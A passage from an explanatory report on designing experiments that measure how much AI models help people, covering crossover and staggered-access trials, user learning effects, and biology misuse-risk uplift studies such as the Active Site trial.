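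The statistician Peter Freeman showed in 1989 that the procedure is also misleading when there is no carryover. Senn (2020), in *Testing Times*, illustrates this with 1,000 simulated trials of 24 patients each, in which the two treatments were equally good and nothing carried over. At a 5 percent threshold, about 50 trials should have shown a significant difference by chance, but the procedure gave a significant difference in 91. Among the 99 trials in which the carryover test was significant, the first-stage comparison was significant in 48.

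These false alarms occur when one group contains abler people by chance. That group's totals are higher, which looks like carryover, so the analyst switches to the first-stage comparison. But that comparison is between the same unequal groups, so the treatment the abler group took first looks better. The crossover estimate would have avoided this bias because it compares each person with themselves. More than 30 years after Freeman's paper, Senn reported in *Viewpoint* that people were still using the procedure.

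It is better to choose the analysis before seeing the data, based partly on the size of the trial. With the 30 people above and the carryover from the example, the typical error, counting both bias and chance, is about 2.4 points for the crossover and 3.7 for the first stage alone. With 200 people, it is 2.1 for the crossover and 1.4 for the first stage. Adding participants reduces the error due to chance but not the crossover's bias, so the first stage alone is more accurate with about 85 people or more.

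The crossover has a bigger advantage if the question is only whether the new model is better, not by how much. According to a formula in *Using the Maximum Test Statistic in the Two-Period Crossover Clinical Trial*, the crossover is more likely than the first stage alone to detect a difference if the ratio of carryover to treatment effect is below 2 − √(2(1 − ρ)). For a correlation (ρ) of 0.7, that limit is 1.23, and the ratio in the example is 4/8, or 0.5.

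Researchers can also report both results if they name the main one in advance. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) does this for a crossover in which AI helped people diagnose lung disease. AI raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 2.31 in the full crossover and 2.48 in the first stage alone. The two figures are close enough that carryover is unlikely to have changed the conclusion.

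### Carryover in software engineering experiments

Software engineering experiments resemble uplift studies more than drug trials do, because participants apply techniques they have learned. Vegas and colleagues searched 930 papers from 2012 to 2014 and found 82 that reported experiments with human participants. Nearly half of those papers, and 55 percent of the experiments in them, used crossover designs.

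None of the crossover papers assessed dealt with carryover in the design of the experiment. Two mentioned it but confused it with practice or fatigue, which are period effects. In 29 percent of the papers, the researchers used statistical tests meant for separate groups of people, which ignore the link between scores from the same person.

Some statisticians recommend leaving carryover out of the analysis. Vegas and colleagues cite a review that tested 324 crossovers for carryover on two outcomes. The test was significant in 37 crossovers for one outcome and 34 for the other, when about 32 would be expected by chance. But they don't think software engineers can rely on this finding, since medicine has had much longer to learn what causes carryover and how to prevent it. They recommend repeating an experiment with a different design, such as a parallel trial, to see whether the result holds.

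Researchers can also add a third stage in which people use one of the models again. *Extension of Grizzle's Classic Crossover Design* explains that this lets researchers estimate the carryover. To do so, they usually assume that what people carry over from a model has the same effect whichever model they use next. That is doubtful for AI, because a habit learned on the new model may help people who continue with it and hurt those who go back to the old one. Senn argues in *Is the 'simple carry-over' model useful?* that the usual models of carryover are unreasonable even for drugs, and are no substitute for good reasons to believe that carryover is small.

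### Matching and rotating the tasks

People can't do the same task twice without remembering some of it, so a crossover needs at least two tasks. If everyone did task X with the old model and task Y with the new one, an easier task Y would make the new model look better. Researchers can avoid this by counterbalancing, which means arranging the orders so that each model appears equally often with each task and in each stage:

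| Group | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old model, task X | New model, task Y |
| 2 | New model, task X | Old model, task Y |
| 3 | Old model, task Y | New model, task X |
| 4 | New model, task Y | Old model, task X |

Groups 1 and 2 alone are enough to cancel a difference in difficulty between the tasks, since everyone in them does task X first and the difference becomes part of the period effect. With all four groups, researchers can also tell whether the model effect varies with the task or with the stage, which they can't do with only those two. The drawback of using all four is that people who have just done task X may describe it to people who are about to start it.

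The tasks should still be similar in kind and difficulty. If task Y is so easy that everyone gets full marks, scores on it won't differ between the models, even with counterbalancing. Researchers can check the difficulty beforehand by giving both tasks to a separate group.

Some crossovers have three conditions. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) used a crossover with 101 physicians to compare conventional resources, a chat interface with GPT-5.4, and any tools the physicians liked. Researchers often arrange three conditions in a Latin square, a set of orders in which each condition appears once in each stage, such as ABC, BCA and CAB. These orders balance period effects but not carryover, because B always comes straight after A unless it is first.

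Using all six orders solves this problem, since each condition then follows each of the others equally often. Unequal carryover still doesn't cancel, because no condition follows itself. If people learn a lot from using one model, their scores rise in the other conditions but not in that model's own. If carryover lasts for one stage, a third of the difference in carryover between two models remains as bias, compared with half in the two-model crossover. Massacci, Papotti and Paramitha provide algorithms for building balanced designs when an experiment varies several things at once.

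### Switching from task to task

METR's trials with software developers can be seen as rapid crossovers, since each developer switched many times between working with and without AI. This repeated switching allowed the first trial to give an informative result with only 16 people.

Tasks differ much more than the matched pair in an ordinary crossover, so the analysis has to allow for their difficulty. Becker and colleagues used the equation

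log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast)

where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not. The forecast is how long the developer had expected the task to take without AI. The change in time is e^β − 1, so a β of about 0.17 corresponds to the published increase of 19 percent. By chance, the tasks with AI had longer forecasts, averaging 116 minutes against 106, and without the adjustment the increase would have been 34 percent. Developers made their forecasts before they knew whether they could use AI, so the adjustment can't introduce a bias.

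Randomising tasks doesn't remove carryover, but it can keep it from biasing the comparison. Suppose researchers toss a coin before each task to choose the old or the new model. Whichever model comes up, the previous task is equally likely to have used either one. If carryover doesn't depend on which model comes next, both models benefit from it equally, and with the numbers from the example the trial would give the correct difference of 8 points. The two-order crossover gives 6 because in its second stage each model always follows the other.

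However, the 8 points apply to people who keep using both models. People who used only the new model would score 69 in the second stage (50 + 8 + 5 + 6), and people who used only the old one would score 57 (50 + 5 + 2). This 12-point difference is the relevant one for a company deciding which model to give its staff permanently.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) analyses the same problem for algorithms that recommend a decision, such as a diagnosis. In one of its models, people gradually learn when to accept the recommendation. Suppose constant use eventually adds 20 percentage points to their accuracy. People who get recommendations for a random half of their decisions gain only 10 points from learning, so a long trial understates the benefit of constant use by 10 points. If repeated errors instead lead people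 to ignore the recommendations, the trial overstates the benefit, because its participants see fewer errors than constant users would.

These figures depend on the assumption that people with half the exposure never acquire more than half the skill. If they keep what they learn, they will eventually catch up and the bias will shrink. Many researchers don't consider the problem. Of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour over repeated use.

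Task-by-task randomisation also relies on assumptions about how people organise their work:

- **The order of tasks doesn't favour either condition.** METR's developers chose the order themselves after learning which tasks allowed AI. If they did the tasks without AI while they were fresh, AI would look slower than it was. Nobody reported doing this, but Becker and colleagues couldn't rule it out.
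- **People finish the tasks they are given.** In the first trial, developers failed to complete 7 tasks without AI and 6 with it, apart from those they dropped deliberately. Among developers who finished everything, the slowdown was 21 percent, so unfinished tasks probably made little difference. In the later trial, more of the missing tasks were ones without AI.
- **Each task has its own working time.** This was no longer true for METR's developers once they began working on one task while an agent worked on another.

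### When a crossover is suitable

A crossover works best when people have little left to learn from either model. Researchers can give participants several hours of practice with both models before the trial. People usually improve most over the first few tasks, so they should learn less during the trial itself, and any difference in carryover should be smaller. The result then applies to people who already know both models. This may suit a company whose staff switch between them, but it provides little evidence about newcomers.

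A crossover design is also useful when participants are scarce. If only 30 specialists in a field are available, a parallel trial would detect only a very large model effect, and the crossover's extra precision may justify accepting a small bias. The tasks should be short and separate, so that solving one doesn't reveal the answer to the next.

A crossover is a poor choice if the first stage changes what people can do in the second. A novice who learns a laboratory method from the new model still knows it after switching to the old one. The same problem arises when comparing AI with no AI, because people may keep using an approach the AI suggested. It is also harder to hide which model people are using in a crossover, because each person sees both and can compare their speed and style.

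If researchers can recruit a few hundred people, they can base their main analysis on the first stage, treating it as a parallel trial, and use the second stage as a supplement. The second stage shows how people perform just after changing models, which a company planning an upgrade may want to know.

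## Staggered starts and withdrawals that measure learning directly

In a crossover, whatever people learn in the first stage and carry into the second is a source of error. Researchers can measure this learning directly by staggering access. They let people start using one fixed model on different, randomly assigned dates, then test everyone on the same day. People who started three months earlier and people who started that morning do the same tasks with the same model. Any difference between their scores, apart from chance, comes from what the earlier group did in those three months.

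A lottery for start dates also removes the self-selection that made Anthropic's comparison of long-standing and newer Claude users hard to interpret.

### How Google measured what users learn about advertisements

Google faced this problem with ads on its search pages. Users may learn to ignore ads if they keep seeing poor ones, or become more willing to click if the ads are useful. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to measure this learning.

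An ordinary online A/B test shows some users the existing page A and others a changed page B. If Google ran one for months, the difference in clicks could change because users learned, but also because the immediate effect of B varies with the season and with other updates to the search engine. This variation can be larger than the effect of learning. Hohnhold and colleagues found it practically impossible to remove with statistical models, so they changed the design of the experiment.

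Their post-period design has three steps:

1. Both groups see page A for a while, to check that they behave alike.
2. For several months, one group continues with A and the other sees B.
3. Both groups see A again, and Google compares their clicks.

Everyone sees the same page in the last step, so a difference in clicks must come from what people saw earlier. But Google learns nothing about users' behaviour until the months with B are over.

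The cookie-cookie-day design gives a result every day. It takes its name from cookies, the small files by which Google recognises a browser:

1. One group of browsers sees page B every day.
2. Each day, Google draws a new random set of browsers from a large pool that normally sees A, and shows them B for that day only.
3. Google compares the clicks of the two groups on that day.

Both groups see B, but one has seen it for weeks and the other has seen almost only A. The difference between the groups on day 30 is the effect of the earlier exposure to B, and the differences from day 1 to day 30 form a learning curve.

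Google tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of its ads in this way. Each time, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. Exponential curves with the same learning rate fitted all ten reasonably well. Whether willingness to click rose or fell depended on the quality of the ads people had seen. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) measured that quality by the relevance of the ad and the quality of the page it led to. The effects were strong on smartphones, and Google responded by cutting the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

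People who never delete their cookies may be unusual, which could bias a study lasting months. Hohnhold and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, because such a bias wouldn't be expected to vary with the quality of the advertisements. However, willingness to click isn't a skill, so the learning rates themselves can't be applied to people working with AI.

In an uplift study, A would be working alone and B would be working with AI. A post-period, in which everyone works without AI, would show whether months of using it had left people better or worse at the task itself. A cookie-cookie-day comparison would show how much more the experienced users gained from the AI than new users did when everyone had it.

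### Four effects of access to AI

Statisticians have since given these quantities exact definitions. *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation* (Basse, Ding and Toulis, 2019) starts from an experiment that sent households a monthly report on their energy use. Households used less energy after the first report, but the effect shrank greatly after a few more. Basse and colleagues therefore separated the effect of receiving a treatment for the first time from the effect of having received it before, which they called habituation. Wang and Baiocchi apply this distinction to people who make decisions with an algorithm's help, and define four effects.

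Let Y(past, now) be the average score on the test day. The first number is 1 if people had the AI throughout the months before and 0 if they never had it, and the second is 1 if they have it today and 0 if they don't. Then

global = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

immediate = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

habituation = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)

skilling = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

The global effect compares people who have always had the AI with people who never have. The immediate effect is the gain on the first day of use. Habituation is what earlier months of use add for someone who has the AI today, and equals the global effect minus the immediate effect. The skilling effect is how those months change the performance of someone who has just lost access. If it is negative, people have become worse at working alone than they would have been if they had never had the AI.

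Researchers can estimate all four with four randomly assigned groups. The scores below continue the earlier example, in which analysts scored 40 alone, 50 on their first day with model A and 62 after three months. The score for people who lose access is new.

| Group | First three months | Test day | Score |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Always | AI | AI | 62 |
| Never | No AI | No AI | 40 |
| Later start | No AI | AI | 50 |
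| Early stop | AI | No AI | 37 |

The global effect is 62 − 40 = 22 points, and the immediate effect is 50 − 40 = 10 points. Habituation is 62 − 50 = 12 points, and the skilling effect is 37 − 40 = −3 points. In the terms used earlier for the analysts, the immediate effect is uplift today, the global effect is uplift after learning, and habituation is the learning effect.

The 12 points reflect differences in both elicitation skill and task skill. The later starters spent three months practising the task without AI, while the always group practised it with AI, and the skilling effect suggests that the always group learned 3 points less about the task. If knowing the task helps people equally with and without AI, then learning to use the AI added 15 points and weaker task skills subtracted 3.

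Habituation also includes changes in enthusiasm. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a Microsoft experiment that replaced the Outlook.com button on a news page with one for the Mail app. Clicks on the button were 28 percent higher overall, but the difference fell rapidly from day to day. Microsoft thinks people clicked because they expected the old button, and it stopped the experiment early. Someone using AI for the first time may likewise send many prompts out of curiosity or confusion. An uplift study should therefore compare the quality of finished work, since the number of prompts could fall while people improve.

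If the immediate effect is negative and habituation is positive, the AI makes people worse at first and they then learn to benefit from it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest training people before they use such a tool on real decisions, or redesigning it to be easier to learn. This pattern could explain the slowdown in METR's first trial. Giving developers Cursor on random dates several months apart would have tested that explanation without relying on the two developers who happened to have long experience with it. If the immediate effect is positive and habituation is negative, people may have begun to trust the AI too much or to ignore it. The four effects can't show which happened, so Wang and Baiocchi also recommend interviewing participants.

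### The double wedge and what it costs

The full design repeats the comparison over many periods. In each period after the first, one group gains access and another loses it. Wang and Baiocchi call this a stepped double wedge, because the starting and stopping dates form two staircases on a chart. A study with five periods has ten groups: one that always has access, one that never does, four that start late and four that stop early. The late starters count as never users until they start, and the early stoppers count as always users until they stop.

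Wang and Baiocchi also derive group sizes that limit the worst possible total error across the four effects. For five periods and 1,000 people, their formula gives about 124 always users, 148 never users, 424 people in the later-start groups and 304 in the early-stop groups. By the last period, only the 272 always and never users can contribute to the estimate of the global effect. The estimate's standard error is then about 1.9 times as large as in a parallel trial that gives half of the 1,000 people the AI throughout, so the parallel trial is better if researchers want only the global effect.

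The design with four groups and a single test day is cheaper. It needs 98 people in each group, or 392 in total, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a habituation effect of 0.4 standard deviations. Researchers who don't need to estimate the skilling effect can leave out the early-stop group and recruit 294 people.

Few studies have tried anything like this. Wang and Baiocchi's review of 274 trials found 51 that dealt with changing behaviour at all, and only two that used the kind of staggered start common in medicine, in which whole groups such as hospital wards begin at different times.

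### Why randomising each decision gives a different answer

Another 52 of the trials randomised individual decisions, so everyone in them has a mixed history, as in METR's trials. These trials therefore include neither of the two groups that the global effect compares.

This biases the estimate when people gradually learn which recommendations to accept, and it can also do so when they simply become more trusting. Suppose an algorithm for yes-or-no decisions is right 80 percent of the time, and constant users come to agree with it 20 percentage points more often. Each extra agreement replaces a decision that would have been right 20 percent of the time with one that is right 80 percent of the time, so accuracy rises by 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 12 points. In Wang and Baiocchi's model, people who have help with half their decisions develop only half of this extra agreement. Over a long trial,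 the estimate is therefore 6 points below the effect of constant use.

Giving help with 90 percent of decisions would reduce the error to 1.2 points. But this would leave few unassisted decisions for comparison, and those would come from people used to having help.

Randomising decisions is still much more precise. In simulations of the same kind of growing agreement, the double wedge needed about 175 people to have a smaller typical error than randomising decisions when constant use raised agreement by 20 points, 833 when it raised it by 10, and 3,678 when it raised it by 5. The median trial in the review had 89 people. In a trial of that size, the biased estimate of the global effect from randomising decisions may well be closer to the truth than the unbiased one from the double wedge. But randomising decisions still can't give the immediate, habituation and skilling effects without strong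 assumptions about how people adapt.

### Applying the design to chatbots

Wang and Baiocchi assume an algorithm that stays the same throughout the trial and gives one recommendation for each decision. They point out that language models violate both assumptions, since the models can adapt to information about the user and write long answers that depend on the user's prompts.

The design can handle long answers because the four effects are differences between the average scores of randomly assigned groups, and a score can be a report's grade or whether a diagnosis was correct. A model that adapts to its users is harder to deal with. If an assistant stores three months of conversations, the always group has both more experience and an assistant with more information about their work, and the habituation effect combines the two. *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems* (Munro,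 Jones and colleagues, 2023) studies user learning on online platforms that adapt to their users. In an uplift study, researchers could switch the memory off for everyone, or keep it on and give a random half of the always group a blank account on the test day. The difference between the halves would show how much of the gain came from the assistant's memory, though people with blank accounts might need a little time to explain their work again.

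Participants may also change their behaviour if they can anticipate their future treatment, which Basse and colleagues warn makes the analysis more complicated. For example, an analyst who knows that AI access begins in April may put off learning a tedious method in March, and then do unusually badly without AI. Researchers can avoid this by not announcing the dates, or at least by testing people on set tasks that they can't postpone.

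Experienced users may pass on what they know to colleagues who start later. If the later starters learn half of the useful habits this way before the test, a habituation effect of 12 points could appear as 6. Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole sites or teams when people influence each other. This design needs more participants, because people in the same team tend to have similar scores.

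### Adding a second model

Staggered access to one fixed model, A, measures learning but not progress in AI. Researchers can measure both by dividing the groups again on the test day, when a new model, B, is available. Half of the people who have AI that day get A and half get B, without knowing which.

| First three months | No AI | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI | 40 | 50 | 54 |
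| Model A | 37 | 62 | 69 |

In the table, the learning effect with model A is 62 − 50 = 12 points. The model effect is 54 − 50 = 4 points for newcomers and 69 − 62 = 7 for experienced users, so the interaction is 3. A company that tested newcomers on A in January and experienced users on B in April would have seen scores rise by 19 points. Of those, 12 come from learning, 4 from the model and 3 from the interaction, which appears only when both change.

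A trial that recruits newcomers and experienced users can fill in the same cells, but its experienced users chose to become experienced. Here, who spent three months with the AI was set by lottery, so the interaction measures how much that experience changes the benefit of the new model. Estimating it still requires as many participants as estimating any other interaction.

If B is available from the start, researchers can add people who spend the three months with it. Suppose they score 72 with B on the test day. Three months with B would then raise scores with B by 18 points, compared with 15 points for three months with A. Most of the skill people gained on the old model would have carried over to the new one.

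The table also shows the danger of a simpler method. Sadeghi and colleagues developed it for Microsoft, which runs more than a thousand experiments a month and can't give each one a complicated design. The method needs only the always and never groups, and counts any growth in the difference between them as learning. Staggered starts in equal groups would need about 11 times as many people for the same precision, assuming 12 weekly measurements and a correlation of 0.7 between a person's scores in different weeks.

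But the method that compares only always and never users assumes that a beginner would gain as much from the AI in April as in January. If everyone with AI moves from A to B in April, the difference between the two groups grows from 10 points to 29, and the method counts all 19 as learning. Comparing experienced users with people who start on B that day gives 69 − 54 = 15 points, which excludes the 4 that B adds for newcomers. Sadeghi and colleagues consider such large changes rare in their experiments. These changes are much more likely in a study of AI, where the provider may replace the model every few months.

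### Staggering an upgrade

Keeping people away from AI for three months may be impractical, as METR's recruitment problems suggest. A company can instead let everyone keep the old model and give teams the new one on different, randomly chosen dates. Nobody has to work without AI, and a company that can't upgrade everyone at once has to choose an order anyway.

The four effects then compare B with A. With the numbers from the earlier example of habits that suit only one model, uplift would be 22 points for teams that have not upgraded, 25 for teams that upgraded today, and 30 for teams that upgraded months ago. The immediate effect of the upgrade is therefore 3 points, habituation is 5, and the global effect is 8.

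A team that goes back to A after months with B would have an uplift of 17, which is 5 points below the teams that never left A. This version of the skilling effect shows how much people would lose if the new model became unavailable. It doesn't show whether they have become worse at working without any AI, which would take a separate test.

### Training everyone until their scores level off

A simpler way to deal with learning is to train everyone until their scores stop rising, then compare the old and new models in a parallel trial. This requires only two groups, and the result applies to people who know their model well. Researchers can't use it to estimate the effect on newcomers or how long the learning took.

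It is hard to tell when scores have stopped rising. Suppose a person's score varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points, and researchers stop training when the average of the last five tasks is no higher than the average of the five before. Someone who is still improving by 3 points between sets of five would meet this rule by chance about a third of the time. The rule also tends to stop people when the earlier set went unusually well by chance, so the scores from that set exaggerate how good they have become.

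Averaging over 100 people cuts the standard error of the change between two sets of tasks from 6.3 points to 0.6. But a flat average can hide improvement in some people and fatigue in others. It can also be the early part of a delayed learning curve.

Sadeghi and colleagues recommend running online experiments until the effect stabilises, or fitting a curve and extrapolating if it changes slowly. To test how well this works, they added an artificial effect that faded at a rate of 0.333 a day to data from an experiment with about 300,000 users in each group. After 14 days, the estimated rate was 0.339 (standard error 0.052) with the two-group method. With staggered starts, which divided the users among 14 groups, the estimate was 0.581 (standard error 2.107), which is too imprecise to tell whether the change would end within a week or continue for months. A study with a few hundred people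 should therefore use two or three start dates rather than one for every day or week.

Basse and colleagues also say that researchers forecasting long-term effects should first check that the immediate effect is stable from period to period, and then extrapolate only the habituation effect. A rise in the immediate effect could come from easier tasks or a changed model, and there is little reason to expect it to continue at the same rate.

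It is safer to choose the length of training from a pilot, give everyone the same amount, and report how fast scores were still rising at the end. Finding no significant improvement in the last week doesn't show that learning has stopped. If the average rose by 0.5 points that week with a standard error of 0.6, the true rise could be as high as 1.7 points. At that rate people would gain another 20 points over the next 12 weeks, more than the whole learning effect in the analysts' example. Ruling this out requires more participants or a longer final period, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

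## Estimating misuse risk when users will become more skilled

Researchers measuring how much better a new model is than an old one try to exclude the effect of user learning. For a release decision, excluding it can make the new model look safer than it is, because people who want to misuse the model will have months or years to get better at using it.

Suppose 6 percent of beginners can complete a dangerous laboratory task within a few weeks, with or without a new model, so the model's uplift is zero. After a year of public use, people have learned to get good help from the model, and 12 percent succeed with it while 7 percent succeed without it. The uplift is now 5 percentage points, although the model hasn't changed. A trial before release would have correctly measured zero uplift, but a developer who treated that result as a forecast would have underestimated the later uplift.

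### The Active Site trial

The research organisation Active Site ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

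From June to August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory to work alone on five tasks. Together the tasks resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but none involved a dangerous virus. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which participants had access to AI.

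The main outcome was whether people completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with AI completed all three, as did five people without it.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Pipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
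| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. So few participants completed them that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial gives no sign that AI helped novices finish the whole sequence, but it can't rule out that AI doubled their odds of doing so.

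After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helps at all is about 86 percent. Because this analysis wasn't planned in advance, it is weaker evidence. The upper limit of 2.62 applies only to novices using mid-2025 models for eight weeks, and shouldn't be read as a limit on what they could do with a year's practice.

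AI most clearly helped people make partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average (interval one to eleven days). Some of those who got further might have finished with more time, although a single hard step could have stopped them.

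### What the participants learned about AI

All participants had four hours of AI training before they were randomly assigned to work with or without AI. The training covered writing prompts, dealing with invented answers and using features such as image analysis, but included no examples from the study's tasks.

Hong and colleagues report only totals and averages for people's use of AI, not how it changed from week to week. The AI group wrote 23 prompts a day on average, but some people hardly used the models at all. Forty percent never uploaded an image, although a model might have spotted a problem in a photograph of their work. That figure may be too high because it doesn't count images sent to Claude.

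Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it helped them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the models' limitations. It could also reflect learning, since knowing which answers to distrust is part of elicitation skill. Weekly records of use and success would have helped distinguish these explanations, but only partly, because participants also gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August.

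There is little evidence on whether more skilled users would have done better. Heavier users of AI were not clearly more successful on cell culture, the only task with enough successes to analyse. If anything, people who reported more experience with AI before the trial benefited slightly less from using it. But the intervals are wide, and the trial did not randomise experience or amount of use. Hong and colleagues think their trial may underestimate what more proficient novices could achieve, and warn against treating its results as a worst-case estimate.

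### Five ways to allow for future skill

Researchers can train participants before the trial, but this assumes that a few hours or days of lessons can teach what the public will learn over a year. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) interviewed practitioners for *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. Most thought participants should have AI training or experience if the study is meant to find the most a model can do. McCaslin and colleagues suggest training the control group too, in case the lessons also teach some biology.

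A study could test whether four hours of training understates future risk by randomly assigning half of the AI group to four hours and the other half to 40, though people might still learn things from long use that the training doesn't teach. The study should compare how often the two halves succeed at the tasks, because training can change how people prompt without improving their results.

Recruiting people who are already good with AI is quicker, but researchers must then assume that any extra uplift comes from that skill and not from something else about them. In the Active Site trial, people with higher scores on a reasoning test were more likely to succeed at cell culture, and skilled AI users might also reason better than average. McCaslin and colleagues warn that employees of AI companies, who are convenient to recruit, may be more technically sophisticated than many of the people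 a safety study is concerned with.

A longer trial lets participants learn by using the model. Its result applies to the public only if participants learn about as fast as people outside the laboratory and those who stay resemble those who leave. Even in Active Site's eight-week trial, 25 of 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions to count as having completed it. The control group also learns more biology in a longer trial, so uplift could shrink even as the AI users improve. Researchers should therefore report both how many participants in each group succeeded and how long they took.

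A developer that can't wait for a longer trial can project a learning curve from a short one, but the projection depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose practice with the AI has added 6 points of uplift after four weeks and 9 after eight. An exponential curve fits both figures if people make half of the remaining gain every four weeks, and it levels off at 12 points. A power curve fits them equally well if the gain grows by half each time the weeks of practice double, and it reaches 27 points after a year. More measurements would help, but an eight-week trial can't show what happens in the tenth month. Both curves also leave out what users learn from one another and any new tools that other companies build around the model.

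The last option is to repeat the trial a year later with the same snapshot and new participants. The recruitment rules and amount of training should stay the same, so that any rise in uplift reflects what the public has learned in the meantime. This assumes that the new recruits otherwise resemble the old ones and that the internet is no more useful to the control group than before. The second assumption is doubtful because, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, search engines and websites increasingly contain AI-generated material.

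### When a later trial is soon enough

A repeat trial measures the growth in users' skill instead of assuming it, but the result comes after the release. METR argues that this delay can be acceptable if the developer can still tighten the model's safeguards and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. Developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, so before releasing weights they have to rely on trained participants or projections.

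METR proposes running large trials about every six months, alongside quicker tests for each new model. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, so two a year would cost $3.8 million. By comparison, METR puts the cost of two leading biology benchmarks at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Finding staff is a bigger obstacle than money, since the first trial took a team of four more than a year.

Adding a model is straightforward, so each trial could include the previous trial's snapshot as well as a new model, which would separate users' learning from the model effect. But splitting the same 153 people among three groups would leave only 51 in each, too few when success is so rare. By a rough calculation, with a success rate of 6.6 percent in the control group, a trial would need about 280 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling. It would need about 76 per group to detect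 a rise of 15 percentage points, METR's example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find.

Every trial should include a group without AI. If a developer compares each model only with the one before, four releases that each add 3 points will add 12 in total, but no comparison will show more than 3. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem.

### Watching where people get stuck

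Some researchers doubt that laboratory trials should aim for statistical significance. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common, harmless procedure over three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with AI and one without it succeeded on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three.

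If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in the AI group's favour about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that people and circumstances vary too much for formal hypothesis testing to make sense in such studies. They prefer detailed records of what people do at each stage, including their mistakes.

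Such records can help with forecasting, because only some obstacles will disappear with practice. While preparing the pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues found that an earlier version of ChatGPT often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. More skill at prompting might not have fixed that, but switching to o1 seemed to. Participants also complained that o1's answers were too long, which slowed them down, but users can learn to ask for shorter ones.

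Researchers could check this more systematically by giving participants' failed questions to someone very skilled with AI. If that person got a correct answer from the same model snapshot, other users might learn to do so too. If nobody could, the model is probably the obstacle. METR notes that finding the places where a model gave wrong advice means going through hundreds of pages of conversation.

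Records from ten people can show how AI helps or misleads a novice, but not how often. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb for the number of AI users in a study. Someone with a 1 percent chance of giving up after each failure will make about 100 attempts, so even a 1 percent chance of success per attempt matters, and the study should include at least 100 people. That minimum is low, since a group of 100 would have only a 63 percent chance of containing at least one such success. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 300 people.

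### Whether trained participants give an upper limit

The best argument for testing skilled participants before a release is that a null result from them is more reassuring than one from beginners. If well-trained people with a good laboratory and no safeguards in their way still fail, people with less skill and worse equipment will probably fail too.

Participants may not resemble the people of concern. Researchers can't recruit terrorists, and Paskov and colleagues point out that the students and professionals who stand in for them have different motives and constraints. Active Site's participants could work on the tasks only during study hours and couldn't ask anyone for help, while someone determined to cause harm could keep trying for years. Because of these limits, even highly trained participants might do worse than the people they represent.

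Other conditions made success easier. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and half of the participants studied biology-related subjects. These advantages raised the success rate in both groups, so they could have either raised or lowered the uplift. METR says it isn't yet known whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI outside the laboratory.

A positive result with trained participants shows that the model can help someone, but many people of concern may never become that skilled. A developer could test both lightly trained and highly trained participants and report the two results separately, instead of presenting either as the effect of the model. The developer should also state which route to harm the trial covered. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on others.

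A large uplift in laboratory skill wouldn't increase the overall danger by the same factor, because an attack also requires much else. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the Active Site trial with a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by humans.

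### What developers report and how they decide

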